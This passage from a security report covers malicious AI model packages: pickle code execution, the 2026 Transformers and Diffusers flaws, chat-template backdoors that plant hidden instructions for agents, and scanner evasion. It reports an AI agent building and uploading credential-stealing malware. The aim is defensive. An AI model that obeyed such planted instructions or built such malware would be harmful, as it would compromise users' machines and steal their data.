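| Courier | No | Yes, unless the courier can forge the seal | Not always, but it prevents a precise change | Yes |
| Storekeeper | No | Yes, unless the storekeeper can forge the seal | Not always, but it prevents a precise change | Yes |
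| Technician | No | No, the technician has opened the bag | No, the technician can unlock the drive | Yes |
| Operator | No | No | No | Yes, unless the operator changes the files after the check |

The scan misses altered weights in every row because they are only different numbers. It could catch a known worm that the engineer, courier or storekeeper had added, but not one that the technician added after the scan.

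Encryption stops the courier from choosing new weights, but it may not reveal that the courier has corrupted the existing ones. Many encrypted drives use XTS, an encryption method that does not check whether stored data has changed. If the courier changes one encrypted byte, the drive decrypts the surrounding 16-byte block into meaningless values without warning, which spoils eight weights in a model that uses 16 bits per weight. Authenticated encryption would detect the change and reject the data. The courier could still deliver chosen weights by swapping in a counterfeit drive built to accept any password.

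The hash can reveal tampering by four of the five people, provided the developer computed it before the engineer made the copy. It covers only the files in the package, so a malicious shortcut beside them would go unnoticed unless someone compared everything on the drive with a manifest. A computer also has to connect to the drive before it can compute any hash, and by then a device posing as a keyboard may already have typed its commands. The technician should therefore connect the drive to the separate computer first, and can then pass the files on using a blank disc from the station's own stock. The officer still has to check the files after that, because the technician could alter them while copying.

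### Is a drive riskier than a download?

A model on a drive lacks the protections of a hub, which can scan uploaded files and, if someone later finds a backdoor, remove the model or warn its users. A public download also has many users, any of whom may notice a problem and report it. An altered drive may have only one recipient, as the Houston disc may have had, so nobody else can spot the change. The machines that receive these drives are often poorly defended as well. Help Net Security quotes a Honeywell director who says much industrial equipment is 10 to 20 years old and generally poorly patched.

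A drive can be safer than a download because fewer people have access to it. If the trainer hands it directly to the user, there is no hub account for an intruder to steal and no similarly named package for the user to download by mistake. An attacker has to get physically close to that drive, which is hard to repeat for thousands of victims. If the package is on a write-once disc, later holders can replace the disc but cannot edit the files on it, whereas a repository's owner can change its contents between two downloads.

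An isolated destination computer offers some protection, because malicious code on it cannot easily fetch further instructions or send stolen data out. The code can still do damage. Stuxnet's designers expected the final computer to have no internet access, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the malware itself.

Using a drive loses much of its advantage when the model on it was downloaded from a hub. In Cloudera's procedure, the administrator downloads the model and then carries it, so the package is exposed to all the risks of both the download and the journey. Only a direct handover, like OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos, avoids the hub.

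A user who checks the files against a hash from a separate source, and confirms that the version is current, can detect a substituted package whether it came by post or over a network. For the files themselves, these checks remove most of the difference between the two delivery methods. A drive is still riskier in one respect, because someone has to plug an unfamiliar device into a computer.

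## Code that runs when a model is loaded

A model package can run code on the user's machine through a pickle file, a chat template, or a configuration file that points the loader to Python code. Attackers used all three in 2026, and one package combined them.

### The pickle machine

A pickle file contains instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding the saved object. Python runs them on a small interpreter when it loads the file. *Never a dill moment*, a guide to the format by the security company Trail of Bits, calls this interpreter the Pickle Machine.

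The machine keeps its working values on a stack, where each new value goes on top of the last. Some opcodes add a value, and others remove values, combine them and put back the result. To rebuild the list `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`, for example, the machine first puts an empty list and a marker on the stack. It adds the number 1, the text "2" and an empty dictionary, which is a table that matches keys to values. It then adds 3 and 4, and one opcode moves that pair into the dictionary. Another moves everything above the marker into the list. The last opcode, STOP, returns the value on top of the stack, which is now the finished list.

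The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and a pickle cannot rewrite its own instructions, but two opcodes make the format dangerous by letting a pickle run Python code from outside the machine. GLOBAL imports a function from a Python module, and REDUCE calls that function with arguments from the file. Pickle needs these opcodes because Python can rebuild many objects only by calling the code that creates them.

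The pickle below prints a line and then returns a list containing the number 1.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text "Hello World!" | `print`, "Hello World!" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of arguments | `print`, ("Hello World!") |
| REDUCE | Calls `print` with the text, so the line appears on the screen | An empty result |
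| POP | Discards the result | Nothing |
| EMPTY_LIST | Adds an empty list | [ ] |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 1 | [ ], 1 |
| APPEND | Moves the number into the list | [1] |
| STOP | Returns the list | Nothing |

The program that loaded the file receives an ordinary list, but the call has already happened, so inspecting the list cannot prevent it. An attacker names a more powerful function than `print`. Python has a function that runs any program given to it as text, so pickle's lack of loops does not limit the attacker. GLOBAL can do harm even without REDUCE, because it imports a module, and importing a module runs its code. This only works if Python can find the module on the machine.

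Code in a pickle can also alter the model as it loads. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker could make the change depend on the time of day or on the machine's name, language or location. Two users could load identical files, with identical hashes, and end up with different models in memory.

### Configuration files that lead to code

In Transformers, the configuration's `auto_map` entry can direct the loader to Python files in the package. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, similarly lets the configuration name a custom pipeline, the code that connects the parts of such a model. Both libraries are supposed to refuse this code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code`. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) shows that a Diffusers user who has not set it gets an error message that names the file and links to it. Several flaws published in 2026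 let a package run code despite the user's refusal.

### CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers

CVE numbers identify publicly recorded software flaws. CVE-2026-4372 allowed one line in a model's configuration to run an attacker's code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains the steps:

1. Transformers read `config.json` and copied every field it did not handle separately onto an internal settings object, including fields meant only for the library's own use.
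2. One of those internal fields selected the code for attention, the part of the calculation that relates pieces of text to each other.
3. If the field's value had the form `owner/repository`, the library treated it as the address of a kernel, a package of fast code for graphics processors, on Hugging Face.
4. The library downloaded that package and imported it, which ran the Python code inside. It did not check `trust_remote_code` first.

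The developers had anticipated part of the problem. Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration, but not when it read one. When reading, it replaced a similar public field with the user's own choice.

The malicious code was in a separate repository, so a user who inspected every file in the model package would have found only one unusual line. An isolated machine would normally have been safe from this attack because it could not download the kernel.

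Pluto Security found the flaw in `transformers` versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the user had also installed the optional `kernels` package. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable steps. Hugging Face published that release on 29 August 2025 and the corrected version on 4 March 2026. The official record appeared 81 days later, on 24 May. Around that time, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads.

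Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. In the same period, people downloaded `kernels` only about 1.7 million times, so probably far fewer machines were open to the attack than the larger figure suggests. Pluto Security replies that these machines were especially valuable, because people install `kernels` on servers with graphics processors, and these servers often hold passwords for cloud services.

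OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another bypass in Transformers 5.2.0. The code for loading LightGlue models overrode the user's `trust_remote_code` setting, so a malicious repository could run its own code.

### The three Diffusers flaws

Diffusers loaded a package from Hugging Face in two stages. A download function read the configuration and stopped if the package contained custom code that the user had not allowed. Otherwise it fetched the other files. A loading function then read the configuration again from the disk, worked out which pipeline to use and imported its code. Only the download function checked for custom code, so an attacker had to make the loading function find code that the download function had missed.

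CVE-2026-45804 was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The download function first requested only the configuration, checked it and then requested the whole package. By default, each request fetched the newest version in the repository. If the repository's owner replaced a harmless configuration with a malicious one between the two requests, the loading function used the malicious one, which had not been checked.

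The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, which is too short to catch a chosen user reliably, but the owner of a popular repository could still catch users by chance. If 10,000 people a day download a model for the first time, at an even rate, about 0.116 downloads start each second, and an average of 0.116 × 0.3 ≈ 0.035 are in the gap at any moment. An owner who switched to the malicious version and back about 29 times would expect to catch one person. Users who specified one fixed version of the repository were safe, because both requests then returned the same files.

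CVE-2026-44827 arose because two functions handled the same files differently. When a user names no custom pipeline, Python represents the missing name as `None`. The loading function converted this value to text and looked for a file called `None.py`, which it ran if the package had one. The download function did not treat that file as custom code. Zaban and Shani trace all the Diffusers flaws to the same time-of-check problem, but this one did not require any file to change during the download. Fetching everything in one request would have closed the timing gap but left this flaw in place.

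A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more ways around the check, which are covered by CVE-2026-44513. In one of them, someone loaded a model from one repository and asked for a pipeline from another. The check looked for the pipeline only in the first repository's list of files, found nothing and let the loading continue.

The other two variants used a local copy of the model. Because the check was part of the download function, Diffusers skipped it whenever the model was already in a folder on the machine. In one variant, the user loaded a local model with a pipeline from Hugging Face. In the other, the folder contained a Python file for one component of the model, and the configuration pointed to that file, so loading the folder was enough to run the code.

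That last variant matters most for models on drives. Someone could copy a package from a drive to an isolated machine, leave `trust_remote_code` off and still run any Python code the package's author had put in it.

Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38410*, the fix for Vancir's variants moved the check into the function that loads all custom code, whether from a local folder or the network. The Hacker News reports the developers' advice for people who cannot update, which includes searching a local copy for unexpected Python files before loading it. Isolated machines may need this precaution for longer, since someone has to carry each update to them.

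Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers that affects users who do allow custom code. The library records which version of the repository supplied the configuration, but some of its loading functions ignore that record and fetch the newest code. The user sees a warning about the new file, but the library runs it anyway.

### Templates that break out and templates that rewrite

Loaders run chat templates without requiring `trust_remote_code`. Some malicious templates are designed to break out of the template language, Jinja, and run code on the machine hosting the model. Jinja is written in Python, and an unrestricted template can move from one Python object to another until it reaches a function that executes commands.

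Whether this works depends on the program that processes the template. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Transformers uses a sandbox, a restricted mode that blocks it, but that servers using plain Jinja are still exposed. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, process templates in a restricted engine that does not run Python. The same weakness can affect other files. *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* (SC Media) reports that a template in a malicious dataset's configuration helped an intruder enter Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026.

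Other malicious templates run no code outside the template language. They change the model's input, either in every conversation or only when the user types a certain phrase, and the added text does not appear in the chat window. A sandbox does not stop them, because templates are meant to add text. The damage depends on how the model's answer is used. A person may believe a false statement or copy a harmful command, and an agent may run the command itself.

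Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* demonstrated this attack on GGUF files in July 2025. It also warned that a repository's web page can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. A reviewer therefore has to read the template in the file itself.

Reading the templates would be feasible because many models share them. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, which tested template backdoors on 18 models and four programs for running them, counted more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which only around 2,600 had distinct templates. Anyone who reads a template can spot an added condition, but few people treat templates as code that needs a security review. Pillar Security also used a defensive template that removed false speaker markers from users' messages and labelled those messages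 as untrusted. Combined with a safety instruction, this template increased seven models' refusals of attempts to bypass their safety rules by an average of 12.5%.

### Malicious packages on Hugging Face

In March 2024, the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when someone loaded them. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) notes that most appeared to be harmless tests by researchers or curious users. JFrog considered ten of the models truly malicious. In the main cases from 2026, loading the model with default settings in up-to-date software was not enough to infect a machine.

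| Case | Dates in 2026 | Repositories | What had to happen before the malware could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Found 7 May | 1, plus 6 related ones | The user started a script |
| Models published by an AI agent | 24 November | 13, including 2 malicious models | The user allowed custom code, or used an unsafe pickle loader or template engine |
| Mir2k | 22–26 November | 2 malicious models | The user ran a command that the model printed |
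| timdedid | 21–22 November | 3 identical models | An AI agent obeyed a hidden instruction |
| Fake game cheats | Mostly 29–30 November | At least 201, plus 3,501 demo pages | The user ran a command from a website, or opened a download |

The Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation added an instruction to run `start.bat` or `loader.py`. The Python script faked model training, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this led to a program that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change the malware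 without changing any file in the repository or its hash.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that suggest automatic generation. Nobody knows how many of the downloads came from real people or how many of those people started the script, so the download count is weak evidence of how far a crude attack can spread, though Pluto Security cites it for that purpose.

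The AI agent's first model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, included two pickle files containing malicious code, a configuration that pointed to Python files with the same code, and a template designed to break out of Jinja. The code collected passwords and keys from the machine it ran on and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, blocks the pickle files by default from version 2.6. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog concluded with high confidence that an agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

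The code first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and exposed the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published mistral-7b-utterance, which contained no weights. Hugging Face did not flag it. The company took down all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

### The five models in the Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, two from the account Mir2k and three from the account timdedid.

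Mir2k added a Windows program to the end of each of two model files, after the weights. Loaders read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they skipped the program. In one of the files, Mir2k also compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners recognise. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker control of the computer.

Both models had clean templates until 26 November, so an earlier review would have found nothing wrong. On that date, Mir2k replaced them with templates that told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool that runs typed commands. The template runs automatically, but the hidden program starts only if the user runs the command, which extracts it from the model file and launches it.

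According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), whenever a user's message contained "What is", the timdedid template inserted a false system instruction telling an agent with PowerShell access to download and run a script. If the agent could run commands without approval, an ordinary question was enough to start the attack. Düzgün could not recover the later part of the malware, so its purpose is unknown.

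The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, including 1,946 for Mir2k's models. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports a total of 2,807 the next day. By then Hugging Face had disabled all five, but a copy of a timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

The word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates what the download counts show, although none of these reports suggests that the attackers inflated them. People who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November received the malware without the instruction that starts it, and later users still had to run the command. The number of affected users could exceed the number of downloads, which Düzgün treats as an upper limit, because someone can download a model once and copy it to several machines, for example on a drive.

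### How common malicious models are

Five of 3,273,389 repositories is about 1.5 per million. All five were among the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, or about one in 45,000 for that format. Düzgün's published findings concern harmful templates and bytes hidden in GGUF files, so they do not give a rate for malicious pickles or Python files. The scan also covered only what was online at the time, so it missed the AI agent's repositories, which Hugging Face had removed two days earlier, and most of the fake game cheat pages, which the attackers created a few days later.

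Other counts are much higher. *Canary*, an undated audit with no named author, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, or about one in 7,700. It may use a broader definition of "malicious" than Düzgün does, or cover models that Hugging Face has since removed. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These are scanner warnings, not confirmed malware, and one model can produce several.

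The number of repositories is also a poor measure of how many people an attack reaches. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes the thousands of pages as advertisements that sent visitors to other websites, so loading a model played no part. A single malicious change to a popular model could affect more people than all of those pages. To measure the harm directly, researchers would need to know how many machines ran the malicious code, which they cannot learn from download counts.

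## Formats, loaders and scanners that block hidden code

Users can keep hidden code from running by choosing a format that cannot contain code, using a loader that blocks unexpected function calls, or scanning a file before they open it. Scanners are the most widely deployed protection for pickle files, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), but tests suggest they are also the easiest to bypass.

### How safetensors stores weights

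A safetensors file has a simple layout, which Hugging Face specifies byte by byte:

1. The first 8 bytes hold a number, N, which is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes hold the header. It lists each tensor (a table of weights) with its name, number type, shape, and the positions where its data begin and end.
3. The remaining bytes hold the weights.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows a header entry from GPT-2, an early language model. The tensor `h.10.ln_1.weight` contains 768 F32 numbers, stored from byte position 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. Each F32 number takes 4 bytes, so the tensor needs 768 × 4 = 3,072 bytes, which is the distance between the two positions. A loader can make the same check for every tensor before it reads any weights.

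This layout has no place for a function call, so a valid file gives the loader no code to run. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, so the loader also needs checking. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues reviewed it for Trail of Bits in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023). After the review, Hugging Face and two partner organisations moved towards making safetensors the default format for saved models (EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*). The project now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may save models in this format (Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

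Safetensors blocks hidden code only in the file that holds the weights. A package can combine a harmless safetensors file with a malicious template, configuration or Python file. The 2026 attack on Transformers through one line of `config.json` would have worked whatever format the weights were in. Safetensors also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

Other formats that look like plain data can be less strict. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes a 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-1550, that let a file in Keras's own format run code during loading, even with `safe_mode` on. Unlike safetensors files, Keras files describe components for the library to build, and an attacker could abuse how Keras found and created them.

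### How many models still use pickle

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. Those with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, but about 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors. The figures do not show which format people loaded.

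*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, using a similar popularity threshold. This suggests that most publishers of popular new models now avoid pickle. It does not show that the overall share fell from 44.9% to 9.3%, because the earlier study also counted older repositories, which may stay popular for years.

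Pickle remains common among uploads overall. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some pickle files hold no weights. Kellas and colleagues found retrained versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors.

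### PyTorch's weights-only mode

A restricted loader still follows the steps in a pickle file, but it checks each function or class named in the file against a list of permitted ones. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, permits the functions and classes needed to rebuild a table of layer names and their weights, plus a few simple types. It also cannot import new modules while reading the file. If a malicious file names a function that runs commands, loading stops with an error.

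Harmless files can fail in the same way. Kellas and colleagues could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of the 1,426, or 15.4%, at least one file named a function or class outside PyTorch's list. There were 36 such functions and classes, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

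These files contain more than plain weights. *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the new weights-only default, warned that it would reject whole saved model objects, NumPy arrays and some specialised tensors. Users can load the arrays and specialised tensors by adding the necessary functions to the permitted list one by one. For whole model objects, the announcement tells users to switch weights-only mode off, which removes the protection.

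Some libraries switch off PyTorch's restricted loader. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so in its own loading function because its models need calls that the restricted loader forbids. Someone who loads a Flair model in the recommended way therefore loads it without the restrictions, and may not realise it.

PyTorch's weights-only mode has also had bugs. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with the mode on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a later flaw that let a file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed the later flaw in version 2.10.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026).

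### Permitted lists made from library code

PyTorch uses one default list for every model. Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall makes a separate list for each type of model by analysing the source code of the library that created the model. The user has to know which library that is, but can usually find out from the model's documentation.

PickleBall starts with the class of object the file should contain, such as flair's text tagger. If the class has its own instructions for rebuilding a saved object, PickleBall permits the function they call and examines the types of data passed to it. Otherwise, it permits the class and examines its subclasses and the types of its parts. It repeats this for each new class until none are left. This produces a list of things a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call.

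If a file refers to something that is not on the import list, PickleBall puts a harmless placeholder in its place and continues. It raises an error only if the placeholder is later used, so a leftover record of training settings does not stop a model from loading.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones from 16 libraries. It loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), which gave the same results as under the ordinary loader. Weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%). Both rejected all 84 malicious models, although Qin and colleagues later found that one of them was harmless.

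| Library | Benign models | Loaded by weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of models. PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries whose models all fail to load in weights-only mode. Most of PickleBall's failures involve the two YOLO libraries, which recognise objects in images. Some of those files fail because they use a different name for a component from the one on the list.

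Making a list took a median of 14 seconds, and using it slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. PickleBall rejected every malicious file in the test, but nobody had designed those files to defeat it. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful. The researchers knew of no such attack, but could not rule one out.

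### How well scanners detect malicious files

Scanners examine a file and warn the user if it looks dangerous. The table gives results for six of them. The results for SafePickle and DITTO come from their developers' own tests.

| Scanner | How it judges a file | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden calls | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
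| ModelScan | List of forbidden calls | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Lists of forbidden and permitted calls | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | List of permitted calls | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| SafePickle | Learned classifier | Ohayon and colleagues, on their own files | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| SafePickle | Learned classifier | Ohayon and colleagues, on Kellas and colleagues' files | 7.0% | 39.2% |
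| DITTO | Language model that reads how the file uses each call | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file and watches for listed actions | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% |

Qin and colleagues' rates leave out files that a scanner could not read. That matters most for ModelScan, which read only 79% of their 1,051 files.

A list of forbidden calls can never be complete, because any of Python's many libraries may contain a function that can run code. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) therefore recommends listing the permitted calls instead. The company built such a list from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

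This is almost the reverse of the 99.5% false-alarm rate in the table, probably because the two tests used different settings. Qin and colleagues describe a version of Fickling that allows only a few basic Python types, whereas Trail of Bits tested a longer list made for machine learning files. Anyone who uses Fickling should check that the longer list is active.

The published figures for ModelScan also conflict. Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every clean file, including those from Kellas and colleagues' collection, where the original test found a false-alarm rate of 6.3%. Two other groups measured low rates, so the 100% false-alarm rate probably comes from how Ohayon and colleagues ran the program or read its output. They also tested ClamAV, a general antivirus program, which caught only 3.8% of the malicious files in their own collection and 26.8% in Kellas and colleagues'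 collection. An ordinary malware scan of a drive is therefore weak protection against a malicious pickle.

SafePickle counts how often each opcode appears in a file and uses a classifier trained on 727 labelled files to flag suspicious proportions. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per file. On files from another collection, its false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to 39%, which suggests that it had partly learned quirks specific to its training files. The paper ranks it above PickleBall on that collection, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 81% against 76%. But for the collection's 82 malicious and 255 clean files, the published error rates give SafePickle an F1 score of only about 59%.

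DITTO addresses a weakness of lists, which can't tell when the same function is harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many YOLO models use it to retrieve an ordinary part of the network. DITTO follows the file's steps without carrying out the risky ones, records how the file would use each suspicious function, and passes this record to a language model for a verdict.

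DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it missed none of the 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 7 of the 959 clean ones. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. The author of a malicious file could also write text for the language model to read, arguing that the file is safe. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

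A scanner can also run the file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. ModelTracer missed nearly half of the malicious files because it looks for a short list of actions, such as opening a network connection, and ignores file reads and writes. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* presents RE-MOAT, a tool that defines which requests to the operating system are normal while a model loads, answers or trains, and flags everything else. The paper reports no misses and no false alarms across 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from earlier research.

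Running a file reveals only what it does during that run, so malicious code that stays inactive until it reaches its target can go undetected. RE-MOAT could also miss code that changes the model's weights in memory, because it looks for harm to the computer.

### How attackers evade scanners

Attackers can hide a dangerous call inside a function that no scanner lists, or pack the file so that the loader can open it but the scanner cannot. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, looked for both kinds of gap. They found 133 functions in Python and its common libraries that an attacker could misuse, and 89% of these got past even the best scanner they tested. They also found 22 ways to load a pickle file through popular machine learning libraries, 19 of which every scanner missed.

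Most of these methods do not get past a restricted loader. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested 61 of Liu and colleagues' samples against weights-only mode, which blocked them all.

Pradhan and colleagues also devised three attacks and made 1,000 malicious models with each. PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 3,000. Two of the attacks require the attacker to persuade the user to switch off weights-only mode, for example in the model's instructions. Some legitimate models need the same step, so the request may not seem suspicious.

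The third attack works with weights-only mode on, but the user must first install the attacker's altered Python package. Weights-only mode then blocked only 39 of the 1,000 models. The attacker has by then already replaced trusted software on the machine, so the result is better evidence of the danger of installing unknown packages than of a weakness in the loader. Pradhan and colleagues believed their attack was the first to get past weights-only mode, but the PyTorch flaw published in April 2025 had already allowed this.

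### Why no scanner can decide every case

Better engineering can reduce a scanner's errors but cannot eliminate them. The computer scientist Fred Cohen showed why in the 1980s, in early academic work on computer viruses. Applied to harmful programs in general, his argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect scanner exists that correctly labels every program harmful or harmless.
2. Someone writes a program that contains a copy of this scanner and runs it on the program itself.
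3. If the scanner's answer is "harmful", the program does nothing and stops. If the answer is "harmless", the program deletes the user's files.
4. Whichever answer the scanner gives is wrong, so a perfect scanner cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is more general. It concerns properties of what programs compute, rather than how they are written. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. Strictly, this applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many for any scanner to check.

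Scanners of pickle files face the same limit, because a pickle file can pass a complete program to Python.

A restricted format avoids the problem because its files are not programs in this sense. No valid safetensors file can make a correctly written loader run code chosen by the file's author, which matches the theorem's exception for a property that nothing has. The checker only has to decide whether the file is valid.

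A restricted loader checks whether a file refers to any import that is not on a list of permitted ones, which is easier than determining whether the file is harmful. A simple comparison always gives the answer, but the loader rejects some harmless files. People still have to decide what belongs on the list. Trail of Bits requires that a permitted import cannot run code, read or change parts of objects, reach other Python objects, or start loading another file.

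### False alarms across a whole hub

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when malicious files are rare. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face covered 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious models. Suppose a scanner catches all five, each in its own repository, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- False alarms: 3,273,384 × 0.01 ≈ 32,734
- Correct alarms: 5
- Share of alarms that are correct: 5 ÷ 32,739 ≈ 0.015%, or about one in 6,500

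At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need almost three years of full-time work to check them all. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean repository in 655,000. RE-MOAT's test produced no false alarms in 77,974 models, but it was too small to establish such a low rate. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 26,000, which would mean about 126 false alarms across the hub.

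The count of five is probably too low, because Düzgün looked for only some kinds of attack. Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier study that used ModelTracer and found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900. If that rate held for the whole hub, about one in ten alarms would be correct.

Hugging Face's own warnings have the same problem. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had marked 2,998 of 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Users who often see such warnings on harmless models have good reason to start ignoring them.

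Scanning is more manageable when a hub first sets aside files that cannot run code. Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in the popular repositories created over one year. DITTO takes an average of 4.2 seconds per file, so a single laptop could check them all in about 11 hours. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 0.7%, it would wrongly flag about 67 files, few enough for a person to review.

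## Tampering with the training instructions

Training a model involves running more of other people's code than loading one does, and relying on data that others collected. In an attack on the training instructions, the victim trains the model on their own machines, but an attacker has chosen part of the code, settings, data or data order. Those machines then produce the altered weights, so the attacker does not need to edit the weights after training.

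The attack can target the machine, the training run or the resulting model. An attack on the machine might steal passwords from a training server. An attack on the run wastes computing time or stops the model from learning. In an attack on the model, training appears to succeed, but the model has a backdoor or reveals private data. Victims may never notice a backdoor, but they usually notice a failed run, though they may blame the hardware.

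### One training step

Training repeats the same step many times. The script runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers were. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. The optimiser, the code that updates the weights, applies a rule whose simplest form is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

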